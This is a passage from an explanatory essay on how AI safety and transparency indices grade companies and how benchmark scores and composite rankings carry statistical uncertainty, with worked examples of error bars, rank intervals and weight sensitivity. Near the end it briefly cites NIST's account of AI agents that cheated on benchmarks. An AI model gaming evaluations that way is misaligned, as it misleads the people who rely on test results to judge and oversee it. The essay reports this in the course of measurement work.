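Publishing the individual grades would not expose errors that the reviewers share. Axios notes that several of them are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Grading every company equally harshly would not change the ranking, but a shared view about which practices matter can. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release model weights, because their customers add the safety controls themselves. A panel with more open-source developers might have been more sympathetic to this argument, although Mistral also scored poorly on safety benchmarks,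 which have little to do with who adds the controls.

Confidentiality makes sense because reviewers may be more candid if companies can't trace a bad grade to them. But the institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers, although with so few of them, a company might still guess who gave it an F.

### When disclosure is what the index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as whether a company discloses how much energy it used to train its model and whether it publishes a policy to protect whistleblowers. Each yes earns one point. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

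A transparency index is right to score silence as zero, because it grades disclosure, and graders can observe whether a company has disclosed something. A company that publishes nothing about its energy use should get a zero for that disclosure, however much energy it used. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explains that even damning disclosures earn the point, such as a company's admission that it doesn't pay its workers a living wage.

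When a company doesn't disclose a safety practice, people grading it for a safety index can't tell how good the practice is. The transparency index gives companies a point for disclosing how they prevent theft of their models. A company with excellent but secret security deserves a zero on that question, but a zero for security in a safety index would be wrong.

Even in a transparency index, a company can get a zero because the search missed information it had disclosed. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's creators, argued in 2023 that a company had not been transparent if a rigorous search found no information, which is a sensible standard for readers with limited time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes a test of how much such a search can miss. For six companies that had not submitted reports, the team searched by hand and also ran an AI agent on the same sources. On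 average, the agent found further information on 13 of the 100 indicators for each company and missed information that people had found on 8. Some of what the agent found was irrelevant, so people still had to check its work.

The team then showed every company its draft score. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added information on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. This raised the average score from about 31 to 41. Some of the extra points reward disclosures that companies made only when asked, and the index is meant to encourage such disclosure. Others correct what graders had missed or misunderstood.

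Yes-or-no questions reduce disagreement between graders but don't eliminate it. Two people independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. Chance would account for much of this agreement, since two people answering at random, with yes 31% of the time, would agree on 57% of the questions. The graders settled their 138 disagreements, an average of between 10 and 11 per company, by discussion. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI finished within 11 points of one another, so different resolutions could have changed their order.

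### The dispute over BLOOM-Z

The sharpest criticism of the index came within days of its launch in 2023, on the blog of EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models. Its four authors objected most to the treatment of BLOOM-Z, a research model that anyone can download. Some of them had worked on the model, and the others belonged to institutions involved in it.

They counted more than ten questions that made no sense for such a model. One asked how many people the model affected, which nobody can know when users run it on their own computers. Others assumed that the developer was storing or selling user data, and BLOOM-Z lost points on seven of these. The critics also found points that graders had withheld for information that was in the BLOOM-Z paper. The index gave the model 53, and their own count gave it 85. (An earlier version, which Lambert (2023), in *How the Foundation Model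 Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, posted on his newsletter, had 87.)

EleutherAI quotes the index's creators as replying that they would give the points to any developer that disclosed that it did not store or sell user data. They also said that releasing a model's weights earned points on six indicators. EleutherAI answered that researchers can't be expected to deny in advance everything someone might one day ask about, and that OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of those six points.

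EleutherAI is right about the inapplicable questions. "Not applicable" means neither "no" nor "unknown", and the usual practice is to leave such questions out of the total. If ten of them earned BLOOM-Z nothing, removing them would raise its score from 53 to 59. Most of the gap between 53 and 85 would remain, and it must come from disputes over evidence and over what counts as disclosure. A 32-point difference is striking for two groups reading the same public documents, even if one of them was defending its own model.

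The charge of bias against open models is weaker when applied to the index's results. *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* acknowledges that many of the indicators are easier for closed models to satisfy, but reports that developers of open models still scored higher in many areas. In the 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek 32 points and Alibaba 26, although both release their models' weights, which don't reveal what data the models were trained on.

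Later editions fixed some of the problems. A company that rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy it used can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that knows. The graders also became stricter about vague answers. A company used to get credit for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The 2025 revision left only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged.

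### The case for scoring silence as failure

There are two good arguments for giving a zero to a company that discloses nothing, even in a safety index. One is that a company that exposes the public to a danger should have to prove that the danger is under control. Drug regulators, for example, refuse to approve an untested drug even though they don't assume it is poisonous.

Refusing to approve a drug can be the right decision even if the drug later turns out to be harmless. A failing grade based on zeros for undisclosed evidence is likewise fair if it means that the company has not shown its practices to be safe. But most people who read an F in a newspaper will take it as a description of how safe the company is. A rule that puts the burden of proof on companies can't establish which of two companies is more dangerous.

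Graders would also have to apply the burden consistently, which is hard when an indicator counts bad events. A company with no reported retaliation against whistleblowers may treat them well, or may have frightened them into silence. Journalists also scrutinize famous companies more closely. Missing evidence tends to help a company on such indicators, so the same secrecy can lower its grade in one domain and raise it in another.

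The other argument is about incentives. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how buyers can infer low quality from a seller's silence. Suppose five companies have true safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and buyers assume that each silent company has the average score of all the silent companies. If all five are silent, buyers assume each has a score of 50, so the companies with 90 and 70 gain by disclosing. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the company with 50 discloses too. That lowers the average to 20, so the company with 30 also discloses. Only the company with 10 is still silent, and buyers can correctly infer that it is the worst.

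If this argument applied to AI companies, a very low score for silence would be an accurate estimate as well as a useful threat. But the argument holds only if disclosure has no downside for the company, its claims are reliable, and buyers know it has the information. AI companies often meet none of these conditions. Publishing the details of a security system may help thieves, and lawyers may advise against describing past incidents while families are suing. A company may also have no result to hide because it never ran the test. The Future of Life Institute reports that none of the nine companies had run trials with people to measure how much its flagship model would help someone cause harm.

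Companies' claims are not very reliable either. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the institute's reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other efforts to suppress dissent. If graders give points for unverified documents and zeros for undisclosed practices, the easiest way for a company to improve its grade is to write more documents. EleutherAI called this "pay-to-win" because large companies can hire people to write them.

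Disclosure can also attract criticism that silence avoids. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external safety tests related to its internal use of a model. It said that outsiders finished testing only after the model had been used broadly inside the company, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess risks earlier. The other companies may do the same or worse. OpenAI still came first for risk assessment, so the reviewers evidently did not mark it down much, but a company's lawyers might still advise against disclosing such details.

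So far, public scores seem to put pressure on companies, but not very steadily. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half had taken part, up from almost none at first. But only five companies answered in each of the last two editions, although the latest asked one more.

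Participation in the transparency index rose and then fell. For the 2024 edition, 14 companies submitted reports and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, Stanford's team contacted 23 companies, and only seven submitted reports. The team scored six of the others anyway because of their importance. The remaining ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, received no score. Many companies surely prefer no score to a low one, so giving zero for undisclosed information can't put pressure on a company that can avoid being scored by not submitting a report.

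An index can keep the incentive to disclose without presenting the zero for undisclosed evidence as an estimate. In the four-indicator example, the index's builder could report that the company has demonstrated 61.5 points and that its true score could be as high as 86.5. The company can raise the first number only by disclosing more, and a reader comparing it with a rival at 70 can see that either company could have the higher true score.

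### How other raters placed the same companies

SaferAI, which also built the cybercrime model, rates companies on their published policies for managing risk. Its 2025 scores appear below with those from the two indices already described.

| Company | Safety Index, 2026 (out of 4.3) | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 | 33% |
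| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 41 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 | 22% |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 18 | – |

All three put Anthropic first, as did AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025. They disagree more about Google DeepMind. SaferAI put it behind Meta because, according to SaferAI's founder Siméon Campos, Google makes few solid commitments in its policies, although it does some good safety research. A rater who gave more weight to research would place Google DeepMind higher.

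The safety and transparency indices rank the eight companies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The main exception is DeepSeek, which ranks fourth for transparency and seventh for safety. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more open, which would make transparency a helpful clue to safety. But we would expect the same pattern if safety reviewers could reward only what they could see. Eight companies are too few to distinguish these explanations. That would require evidence the companies don't control, such as the results of surprise inspections.

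Agreement between the raters is also weaker evidence because they share material. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's list of research to grade existential safety. If SaferAI misread a policy, the mistake could easily appear in both ratings.

Raters who work more independently can disagree widely. In 2022 Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social record, and found that the average correlation between pairs of agencies was only 0.54. Different weights explained just 6% of the disagreement. More than half came from measuring the same thing in different ways. For example, one agency might judge a firm's treatment of workers by its staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits against it.

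## Calculating how far a score could move

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon could separate the effect of weights from that of measurement because six agencies had rated the same firms. The builder of a single index can do something similar without rival ratings by recalculating the score under other defensible choices and seeing how far it moves. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. The result depends on whether the builder varies the test results, the rules that turn them into a score, or unknown probabilities.

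### Error in the test results

The simplest calculation treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. For questions with right and wrong answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula:

standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

Here, s is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, its score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 77.5% to 82.5%.

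The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. MGSM, a maths test, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in English probably can't solve it in Swahili either. Miller therefore adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, or cluster, counting each pair in both orders:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum over pairs in the same cluster of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

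The variance is the square of the standard error, sᵢ is the score on one question, and s̄ is the average score. The extra term is large when a model tends to get whole clusters right or wrong. It raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, and from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

A model may also answer the same question differently each time. Averaging repeated runs reduces this randomness, but not the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. In Miller's example, the model's chances of solving each question are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Compared with a single run, four runs per question halve the variance of the average score, and unlimited runs would remove only two-thirds of it.

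Whether a score's uncertainty should include the luck of which questions were chosen depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy across all similar questions. Intervals for generalised accuracy are wider. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work.

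Keller and colleagues also fit a mixed model, which separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks: word problems about small tables and judgements of whether arguments are valid. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic problems, but their results varied more between questions. A tester with a limited budget should therefore add questions to the table test and repeat runs of the logic test.

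Mixed models need more assumptions than Miller's method. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that a standard mixed model assumes the same correlation within every cluster, while Miller's formula takes the correlations from the data. If the two methods give different standard errors, the correlation is probably stronger in some clusters than in others.

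To compare two models on the same questions, Miller uses the correlation r between their scores:

standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 2 points. A lead must exceed about 5.5 points to be significant at the 5% level if the two models' results are uncorrelated, but only about 3.9 points if the correlation is 0.5. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when the two models' intervals don't overlap, which would require a lead of about 7.8 points here. That rule guards against false positives but misses many real differences.

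Many agent tests have too few tasks to detect small gaps between models. The software package *evalci* (2026) calculates how many questions a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given gap. By the usual approximation, if two models each solve about half of 70 tasks, their scores would have to differ by 24 percentage points for the test to have that chance, or by 17 if their results have a correlation of 0.5.

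### Borrowing strength from other tests

A single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so testers may have fewer than 20 results on a test. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes a Bayesian framework that the UK AI Security Institute built for such small samples. The framework arranges results in levels, such as questions within subjects and subjects within domains, and uses results from one part to improve the estimates for another, which statisticians call partial pooling.

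Suppose a model solves all five tasks in a new domain but about 60% of tasks in other domains. If the domains are similar enough for the results from other domains to count as ten extra tasks, six of them solved, the estimate for the new domain is (5 + 6) / (5 + 10) = 73%, not 100%. If the model had solved 50 out of 50 tasks in the new domain, the estimate would be 93%, because results from other domains matter less when there is more direct evidence.

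Partial pooling works well if a model's abilities are fairly even. If a model has one exceptional skill, such as breaking into computers, pooling underestimates that skill until there are enough direct tests of it. When the skill is dangerous, underestimating it is worse than overestimating it.

For scores close to a safety threshold, Luettgau and colleagues recommend judging by probabilities. If the threshold on a dangerous-capability test is 25%, a Bayesian would calculate the chance that the true rate is above 25%. With 1,000 questions and no prior reason to favour any rate, that chance is about 48% for a score of 24.9% and 54% for a score of 25.1%. The company still has to decide how high a chance it will accept.

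The AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *HiBayES*, reports that the method also worked on results from GAIA, a test of AI assistants, even though models solved some tasks every time and others never. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses conventional confidence intervals instead, but says that Bayesian probabilities are closer to what people think a confidence interval means.

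### Intervals for ranks

A leaderboard's readers want to know how far a model's position could move as well as its score. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, a workshop paper from July, test every pair of models in both directions and count the significant results. If 1 is the top rank:

best possible rank = 1 + number of models that are significantly better

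worst possible rank = total number of models − number that are significantly worse

If 3 of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and 8 are significantly worse, its rank range is 4 to 7. The tests have to account for the number of comparisons. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about five false differences. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests increases.

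They applied the method to results from 15 models on 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated each of a model's 570,000 answers as a separate piece of evidence, the models separated clearly and the ranks looked certain. When they treated each subject as one piece of evidence, the ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. Treating each prompt wording as one piece of evidence gave ranges similar to the first analysis, so differences between subjects mattered more than differences in wording.

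The subject-level ranges are the right ones for a claim about knowledge in general, but calculating them still means treating the 57 subjects as a random sample of all subjects, which they are not. Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest ignoring differences below a set margin, such as 2 percentage points, because with enough answers even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant.

### Error in the scoring

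All these intervals assume that the scoring program works the same way each time and measures what it should. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) checked this assumption for ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One of these, RedSage-Bench, has 30,000 multiple-choice questions. A tester can score them by extracting the answer from the model's written reply or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers.

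| Model | Score from written replies | Score from answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% |

Qwen leads by 40 points with one method and Gemma by 27 with the other. With 30,000 questions, the ordinary standard error of each score is at most about 0.3 points, so a confidence interval would not show that the leader depends on the method. Berriche and colleagues don't think either method is always better.

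Some of the other discrepancies were mistakes. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on one benchmark because the program limited replies to five tokens (short pieces of text). That was below the service's minimum, so the program was grading error messages. With a higher limit, the model scored 81.4%. On another task, Gemma scored 100% because a program counted only the replies it could read, which were two out of 1,000, both correct. Counting the rest as wrong would have given the model 0.2%, and under a standardised procedure it scored 70.9%.

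Standardising the procedures moved nine of the ten models by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. An index builder should correct mistakes like the five-token limit before doing any sensitivity analysis, since averaging a working program with a broken one makes no sense. But using written replies and using answer probabilities are both defensible, so the builder should calculate the score both ways.

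Using an AI model as the grader adds another source of error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that most AI graders rated reliably on a scale from 1 to 7. On a classification task, however, switching the grader changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, although design choices rarely affected accuracy.

More data can make this error harder to notice. Suppose a grader raises a model's score by 2 points. With 100 answers, the confidence interval may extend 10 points in each direction and will usually contain the true score, but with 10,000 answers it extends only 1 point and will usually miss it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. In the paper's applications to safety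 and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small, so the real ones were roughly two to three times as large. Messing recommends a small pilot study with several graders and prompts to measure how much each contributes to the error, though a pilot can't reveal a bias that all the graders share.

### Which model wins if the weights change

A builder can also vary the choices made after testing. To do so, they list the defensible weights, scales and aggregation rules, then draw a combination at random and recalculate the index, repeating these two steps thousands of times. In a weighted average, stretching an indicator's scale affects the ranking in the same way as raising its weight, so a simulation that varies only the weights can also capture some of the uncertainty about scaling.

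Take three models and two indicators. Model A scores 80 and 40, B scores 62 and 62, and C scores 35 and 85. With equal weights B wins with 62 points, against 60 for each of the others. If w is the weight of the first indicator, the scores are:

A = 40 + 40w

B = 62

C = 85 − 50w

B beats C only if w is above 0.46, and beats A only if w is below 0.55. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, B therefore comes first in only 9% of cases. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis reports the share of cases in which each model takes each rank:

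| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| B | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| C | 46% | 4% | 50% |

It also reports how often each model beats each of the others. B beats A in 55% of cases and C in 54%, although it rarely beats both at once. B also has the highest average score and never comes last. It may well be the best choice for someone unsure of the weights, even though its share of first places alone would make it look like a poor one.

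Corrente and colleagues used this method in their version of the European innovation index, with capacities in place of simple weights. They considered only values compatible with the preferences of experts from universities, industry and government. Such information can have a large effect. If an expert says only that the first indicator matters at least as much as the second, A comes first in 90% of the remaining cases and C in none.

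Drawing weights from a uniform distribution can look neutral, but it is an assumption too. It is the principle of indifference again, applied to weights, and its result depends on the range and on what the analyst spreads evenly:

| How the analyst draws the weight of the first indicator | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0% to 100% | 45% | 9% | 46% |
| Evenly from 25% to 75% | 40% | 18% | 42% |
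| From 25% to 75%, with the ratio of the two weights spread evenly | 67% | 14% | 19% |
| Evenly from 40% to 60% | 25% | 45% | 30% |

The second and third rows cover the same weights, but in the third the analyst treats every ratio of the first weight to the second, from 1/3 to 3, as equally likely. Most of that range lies above 1, which favours A. The 9% is therefore not the probability that B is the best model. It would be closer to that probability if, for example, a publisher had surveyed its readers and found that their preferred weights were spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

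### Which choice matters most

Once a simulation has shown that a result moves, the builder can use Sobol indices to find out why. These divide the variance of the result among the design choices. The builder calculates each share as they would the main effect of an indicator, with a design choice in place of the indicator.

Suppose the builder is undecided between weights of 40% and 60% for the first indicator, and between an arithmetic and a geometric mean. Model A's lead over B is then:

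| | Weight of 40% | Weight of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | −6.0 | +2.0 |
| Geometric mean | −9.2 | −1.4 |

If the four combinations are equally likely, the weight accounts for 85% of the variance in the lead and the aggregation rule for 15%, with almost no interaction. The rule matters more to whether A is ahead at all, because A is ahead only when the weight is 60% and the mean is arithmetic. For that yes-or-no result, the weight and the rule each account for a third of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the rest. Builders who looked just at the size of the lead might wrongly conclude that only the weight is worth debating, so they should calculate the shares for the result that people will act on.

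The shares also depend on which options the analyst considers. If the options for the weight were 45% and 55%, its share of the variance in the lead would fall from 85% to 58%. Paruolo and colleagues call this kind of analysis "invasive" because the analyst has to model every source of uncertainty explicitly. Any source the analyst overlooks therefore gets a share of zero.

### A protocol for showing compensation

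Da Silva Vieira and colleagues propose four checks that a builder can run to show how far strengths cancel weaknesses in an index:

1. State how much compensation the aggregation rule allows, and at which stage of construction the index meets each of its requirements.
2. Recalculate the ranking with the generalised mean, from the arithmetic mean down to the minimum, with the weights unchanged. Report which exponent gives the most similar ranking and how many cases change position.
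3. Compare an even profile with an uneven one that has the same arithmetic mean, and report how much of its score the uneven profile keeps.
4. Report the rank range of each case over all defensible methods, weights, scales and thresholds.

If the ranges are narrow, the builder should use the simplest transparent rule. If they are wide, the builder should publish them and explain the choice of rule.

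The third check is useful because names can be misleading. Rules that use only the order on each indicator technically allow no compensation, but in a test with ten invented countries they ranked the one with the worst possible environmental scores sixth, while most of the other rules ranked it ninth or tenth. The check's weakness is that its result depends on where the scale starts. Under one rule, the uneven profile kept 62% of its score on a scale starting at 0 and 90% on the rule's original scale, which starts at 70.

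The result of the fourth check depends heavily on which methods count as "defensible". Across 17 methods, the country with the terrible environment ranked anywhere from first to tenth. It came first only under a method that derives its weights from correlations in the data, and that method gave the environment a negative weight. Without that method and another that also derives weights from the data, the country ranked between sixth and tenth. A builder can make almost any ranking look fragile by including a bad enough method, or robust by leaving out methods that would change it.

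### Tests of the Sentience Readiness Index

Few AI-related indices publish tests like these, but the Sentience Readiness Index (Rost, 2026) does. It scores 31 jurisdictions from 0 to 100 on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems are sentient. AI models score each jurisdiction in six categories, people review the scores, and the index is the weighted average of the six category scores. The United Kingdom has the highest score, 49.

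| Test | Rank correlation with the published index | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the two largest weights by 5 points | Above 0.99 | At most two jurisdictions change tier |
| Equal weights | 0.995 | One changes tier |
| Two categories at 30% each, the rest at 10% | 0.957 | Ten change tier |
| Geometric mean | 0.982 | Average move of 1.1 places, largest move of 5 |

The United Kingdom and the European Union stayed in the top two places in all these tests, and Russia and Turkey stayed in the bottom two. But almost a third of the jurisdictions changed tier despite a reassuring rank correlation of 0.957, so index builders should report both figures.

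Italy moved furthest, from 24th to 29th under the geometric mean. Rost attributes this to a score of 5 for professional readiness and 55 for research, but his table gives 10 and 40. Italy's lowest scores in the table are two 5s, for institutional engagement and public discourse, which would lower a geometric mean sharply. Using the table's figures, Italy's overall score would fall from 24 to about 16, which would also put it in the lowest tier.

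Repeating the scoring revealed a bigger problem than changing the weights did. For the 15 jurisdictions with at least three scoring runs, the standard deviation between runs averaged 4.4 points. The Netherlands ranged from 30 to 50. The jurisdictions ranked 9th to 16th are within 4 points of one another, so their order means very little. Rost reasonably advises readers to rely on the tiers more than the ranks, but even the tiers aren't always stable. He writes that the United States stayed in its tier in every run, but its scores ranged from 38.5 to 50.3 and the tier starts at 40, so at least one run put it below the tier.

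Each test changed only one thing, so none shows the effect of changing the weights, the rule and the scores together. Repeated runs would also not reveal mistakes that the AI models make every time, such as those caused by having less information about countries that publish little in English.

### When nobody knows the odds

A simulation needs a probability for every option. Under ambiguity, an analyst may not have one, but can instead keep the set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. The set might come from experts who disagree, from the Fréchet bounds, or from Manski's bounds on missing values. An option's lower and upper scores are its expected values under the least and most favourable probabilities in the set.

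Suppose a regulator can allow full use of an AI agent, allow limited use, or refuse permission. She thinks the chance of a serious failure is between 1% and 20% and can't say more. In invented units of benefit:

| Decision | Value without a failure | Value with a failure | Lower score | Upper score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 10 | −100 | −12 | 8.9 |
| Limited use | 4 | −10 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

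Limited use is better than refusal at every probability in the set, so she can reject refusal. Full use is better than limited use only if the chance of failure is below 6.25%, so she can't rank those two on the evidence. The result is a partial ordering of her options.

One option can be better than another at every probability even when their ranges overlap. Suppose limited use required audits that prevented nothing and made its result 0.5 units worse at every probability. Its range would be 0.7 to 3.4, which overlaps the range without audits. The regulator should therefore compare options at the same probability, not just look at their ranges.

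She still has to choose, and one way is the maxmin rule, which picks the option with the highest lower score. Here that is limited use. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the rule in 1989, and it also leads to the common choices in Ellsberg's urn. Someone who used a single best guess of 3% would choose full use instead, since its expected value would be 6.7, against 3.6 for limited use.

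*Monitoring Multidimensional Phenomena with a Multicriteria Composite Performance Interval Approach* (Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero, 2021) also calculates a lower and an upper score. The lower score allows no compensation and the upper one allows full compensation. The paper applies this to recycling and waste in 28 European countries, where a wide interval means that a country does much better on some indicators than on others. Austria's interval for waste management was only 80.0 to 81.1. If the minimum and the arithmetic mean are the two ends, model A in the earlier example would score 40 to 60, C would score 35 to 60, and B would score exactly 62. B therefore ranks first however much compensation the rule allows, as long as the weights are equal.

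### Too wide, or too pessimistic

A common objection is that honest ranges are too wide to act on. If the regulator admitted that the chance of failure could be anything from 0 to 100%, maxmin would require her to refuse permission, as it would for almost any new technology. Decision-makers in fields with little data would then always choose to do nothing.

But a wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Limited use is better than refusal for any chance of failure up to about 29%, so the regulator can rule out refusal without knowing whether the chance is 2% or 20%. When the range isn't enough, it shows what to measure. To choose full use with some confidence, she needs evidence that the chance of failure is below 6.25%. About 47 trials without a failure would establish that at the 95% level, if the trials resembled real use. Running trials seems better than replacing a wide range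 with a guess, at least when there is time.

Critics also object that maxmin depends only on the worst case, so an advocate could change the decision just by inventing a frightening possibility. If someone persuades the regulator to raise the top of her range from 28% to 30%, maxmin's recommendation changes from limited use to refusal, even if she considers 30% extremely unlikely.

One reply is that the set should contain only probabilities that the evidence supports, so maxmin doesn't consider every conceivable disaster. That helps, but someone still has to draw the line, and the line can decide the outcome. A better reply is to give the worst case only part of the weight, as Ellsberg proposed:

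value = ρ × value at the best estimate + (1 − ρ) × lower score

Here ρ is the analyst's confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1. With a best estimate of 3%, the regulator would choose full use only if ρ were above about 0.81. Even if she doesn't know her exact ρ, she may well know that it is lower than that.

The table gives refusing a value of 0, which leaves out its worst case. If the agent would find security flaws before criminals did, refusing might do 5 units of harm under some plausible assumptions. A fair use of maxmin has to include the harm from refusing.

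### When each method changes a decision

A buyer who knows her own workload should worry mainly about measurement error. If 70% of her work depends on the first indicator, model A scores 68, B 62 and C 50. The simulated weights are irrelevant to her, and she only needs to know whether A's 6-point lead over B is larger than chance and scoring methods could produce.

Suppose each of the six test scores is typically off by 3 points, with independent errors. At equal weights, the probability that B is truly the best model is then about 62%. More test questions would make it more certain which model is best at equal weights, but would not resolve the disagreement between readers who care mostly about different indicators. A publisher with many kinds of readers would do better to let them set the weights.

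Maxmin matters most when an error would be catastrophic or irreversible and the odds are poorly known. Across all possible weights, A's lowest score is 40 and C's is 35, so maxmin selects B, which came first in only 9% of the simulated cases. That choice is sensible for someone who needs a model with no serious weakness, but not for someone who can use A for one kind of work and C for the other.

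These calculations help only if people take the results into account. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* raises the question of whether users would ignore uncertainty even when shown well-calibrated statistics, and leaves it for others to test.

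## How a single score should be reported

Users can account for uncertainty only if publishers report it. Publishers also have to decide whether to report an overall score at all, which index builders have debated for decades.

### Totals and dashboards

When the United Nations was planning the Human Development Index in the late 1980s, the economist Amartya Sen objected that one number was too crude for something as complicated as human development. Mahbub ul Haq, who led the project, agreed that it was crude but thought only a single number could compete with gross national product for attention. He told Sen they needed a measure "of the same level of vulgarity". Sen helped design the index and later wrote that ul Haq had been right. The index is probably the best example of a single score that worked, because it got newspapers and governments to compare countries on health and schooling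 as well as income.

If a publisher doesn't provide a total, readers will often make their own. *LLM Benchmark Results*, a personal web page, averages version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index with an index from another testing company, Vals AI. A second ranking on the page combines four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which counts for less when it is less certain:

weight of the ECI = 30% × (1 − width of the model's 90% interval / spread of ECI scores)

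If the scores are spread over 40 points, the ECI gets a weight of 27% for a model with a 4-point interval and 15% for one with a 20-point interval. This makes thoughtful use of published uncertainty, but two models with the same results can get different totals only because one has a wider interval.

Tracking trends also requires a single scale. Using its index, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for a third as long. Readers could not see this in a table of separate benchmarks, many of which did not exist in 2023.

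Opponents of a single score prefer a dashboard of separate measures. Sen was on this side too, at least for sustainability. In 2009, a French government commission he led with Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi pointed out that a dial combining a car's speed with its remaining fuel would be useless, because the driver couldn't tell from it whether to slow down or refuel.

The economist Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, objected that a total score hides how an index trades one component against another. In 2010 he coined the term "mashup indices" for composites whose builders get little guidance from theory and are limited mainly by the data they can find. One of his examples was the Human Development Index after it switched to a geometric mean. He calculated that the index implicitly valued an extra year of life expectancy at about 50 cents of yearly income per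 person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's figure was so low because its income score was close to zero, where even a tiny increase has a large effect on a geometric mean.

Andrea Saltelli, who helped write the OECD's handbook, took a middle position, arguing in 2007 that composite indices fall between analysis and advocacy. The United Nations expert group that chose a dashboard in 2026 still proposed a scientific committee to develop headline indicators, according to da Silva Vieira and colleagues.

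The argument about attention is a good reason to publish something short, but it doesn't show that people will then make good decisions. Readers do build their own totals, but that is mainly a reason to publish the data so that they can use their own weights. The car example seems to me the most useful of these arguments because it suggests when a total makes sense. A buyer choosing one model for one job has to weigh everything in a single decision, and a total designed for that job can help. Readers who would respond differently to each indicator need to see the indicators separately.

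### Ten things to print with a score

A publisher who does print a total should do the following:

1. Say what the score measures and which decision it is for. Artificial Analysis calls its index a "more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric", which is hard to test. The claim that an index helps small firms choose an agent for their email could turn out to be false, and someone could check.
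2. Print the profile beside the total. Journalists copy whatever is closest to the headline, and two models with equal totals may have opposite strengths.
3. Give an interval, and name the uncertainties it covers and omits. NIST does the second part well in its account of AI agents that cheated on benchmarks. It warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".
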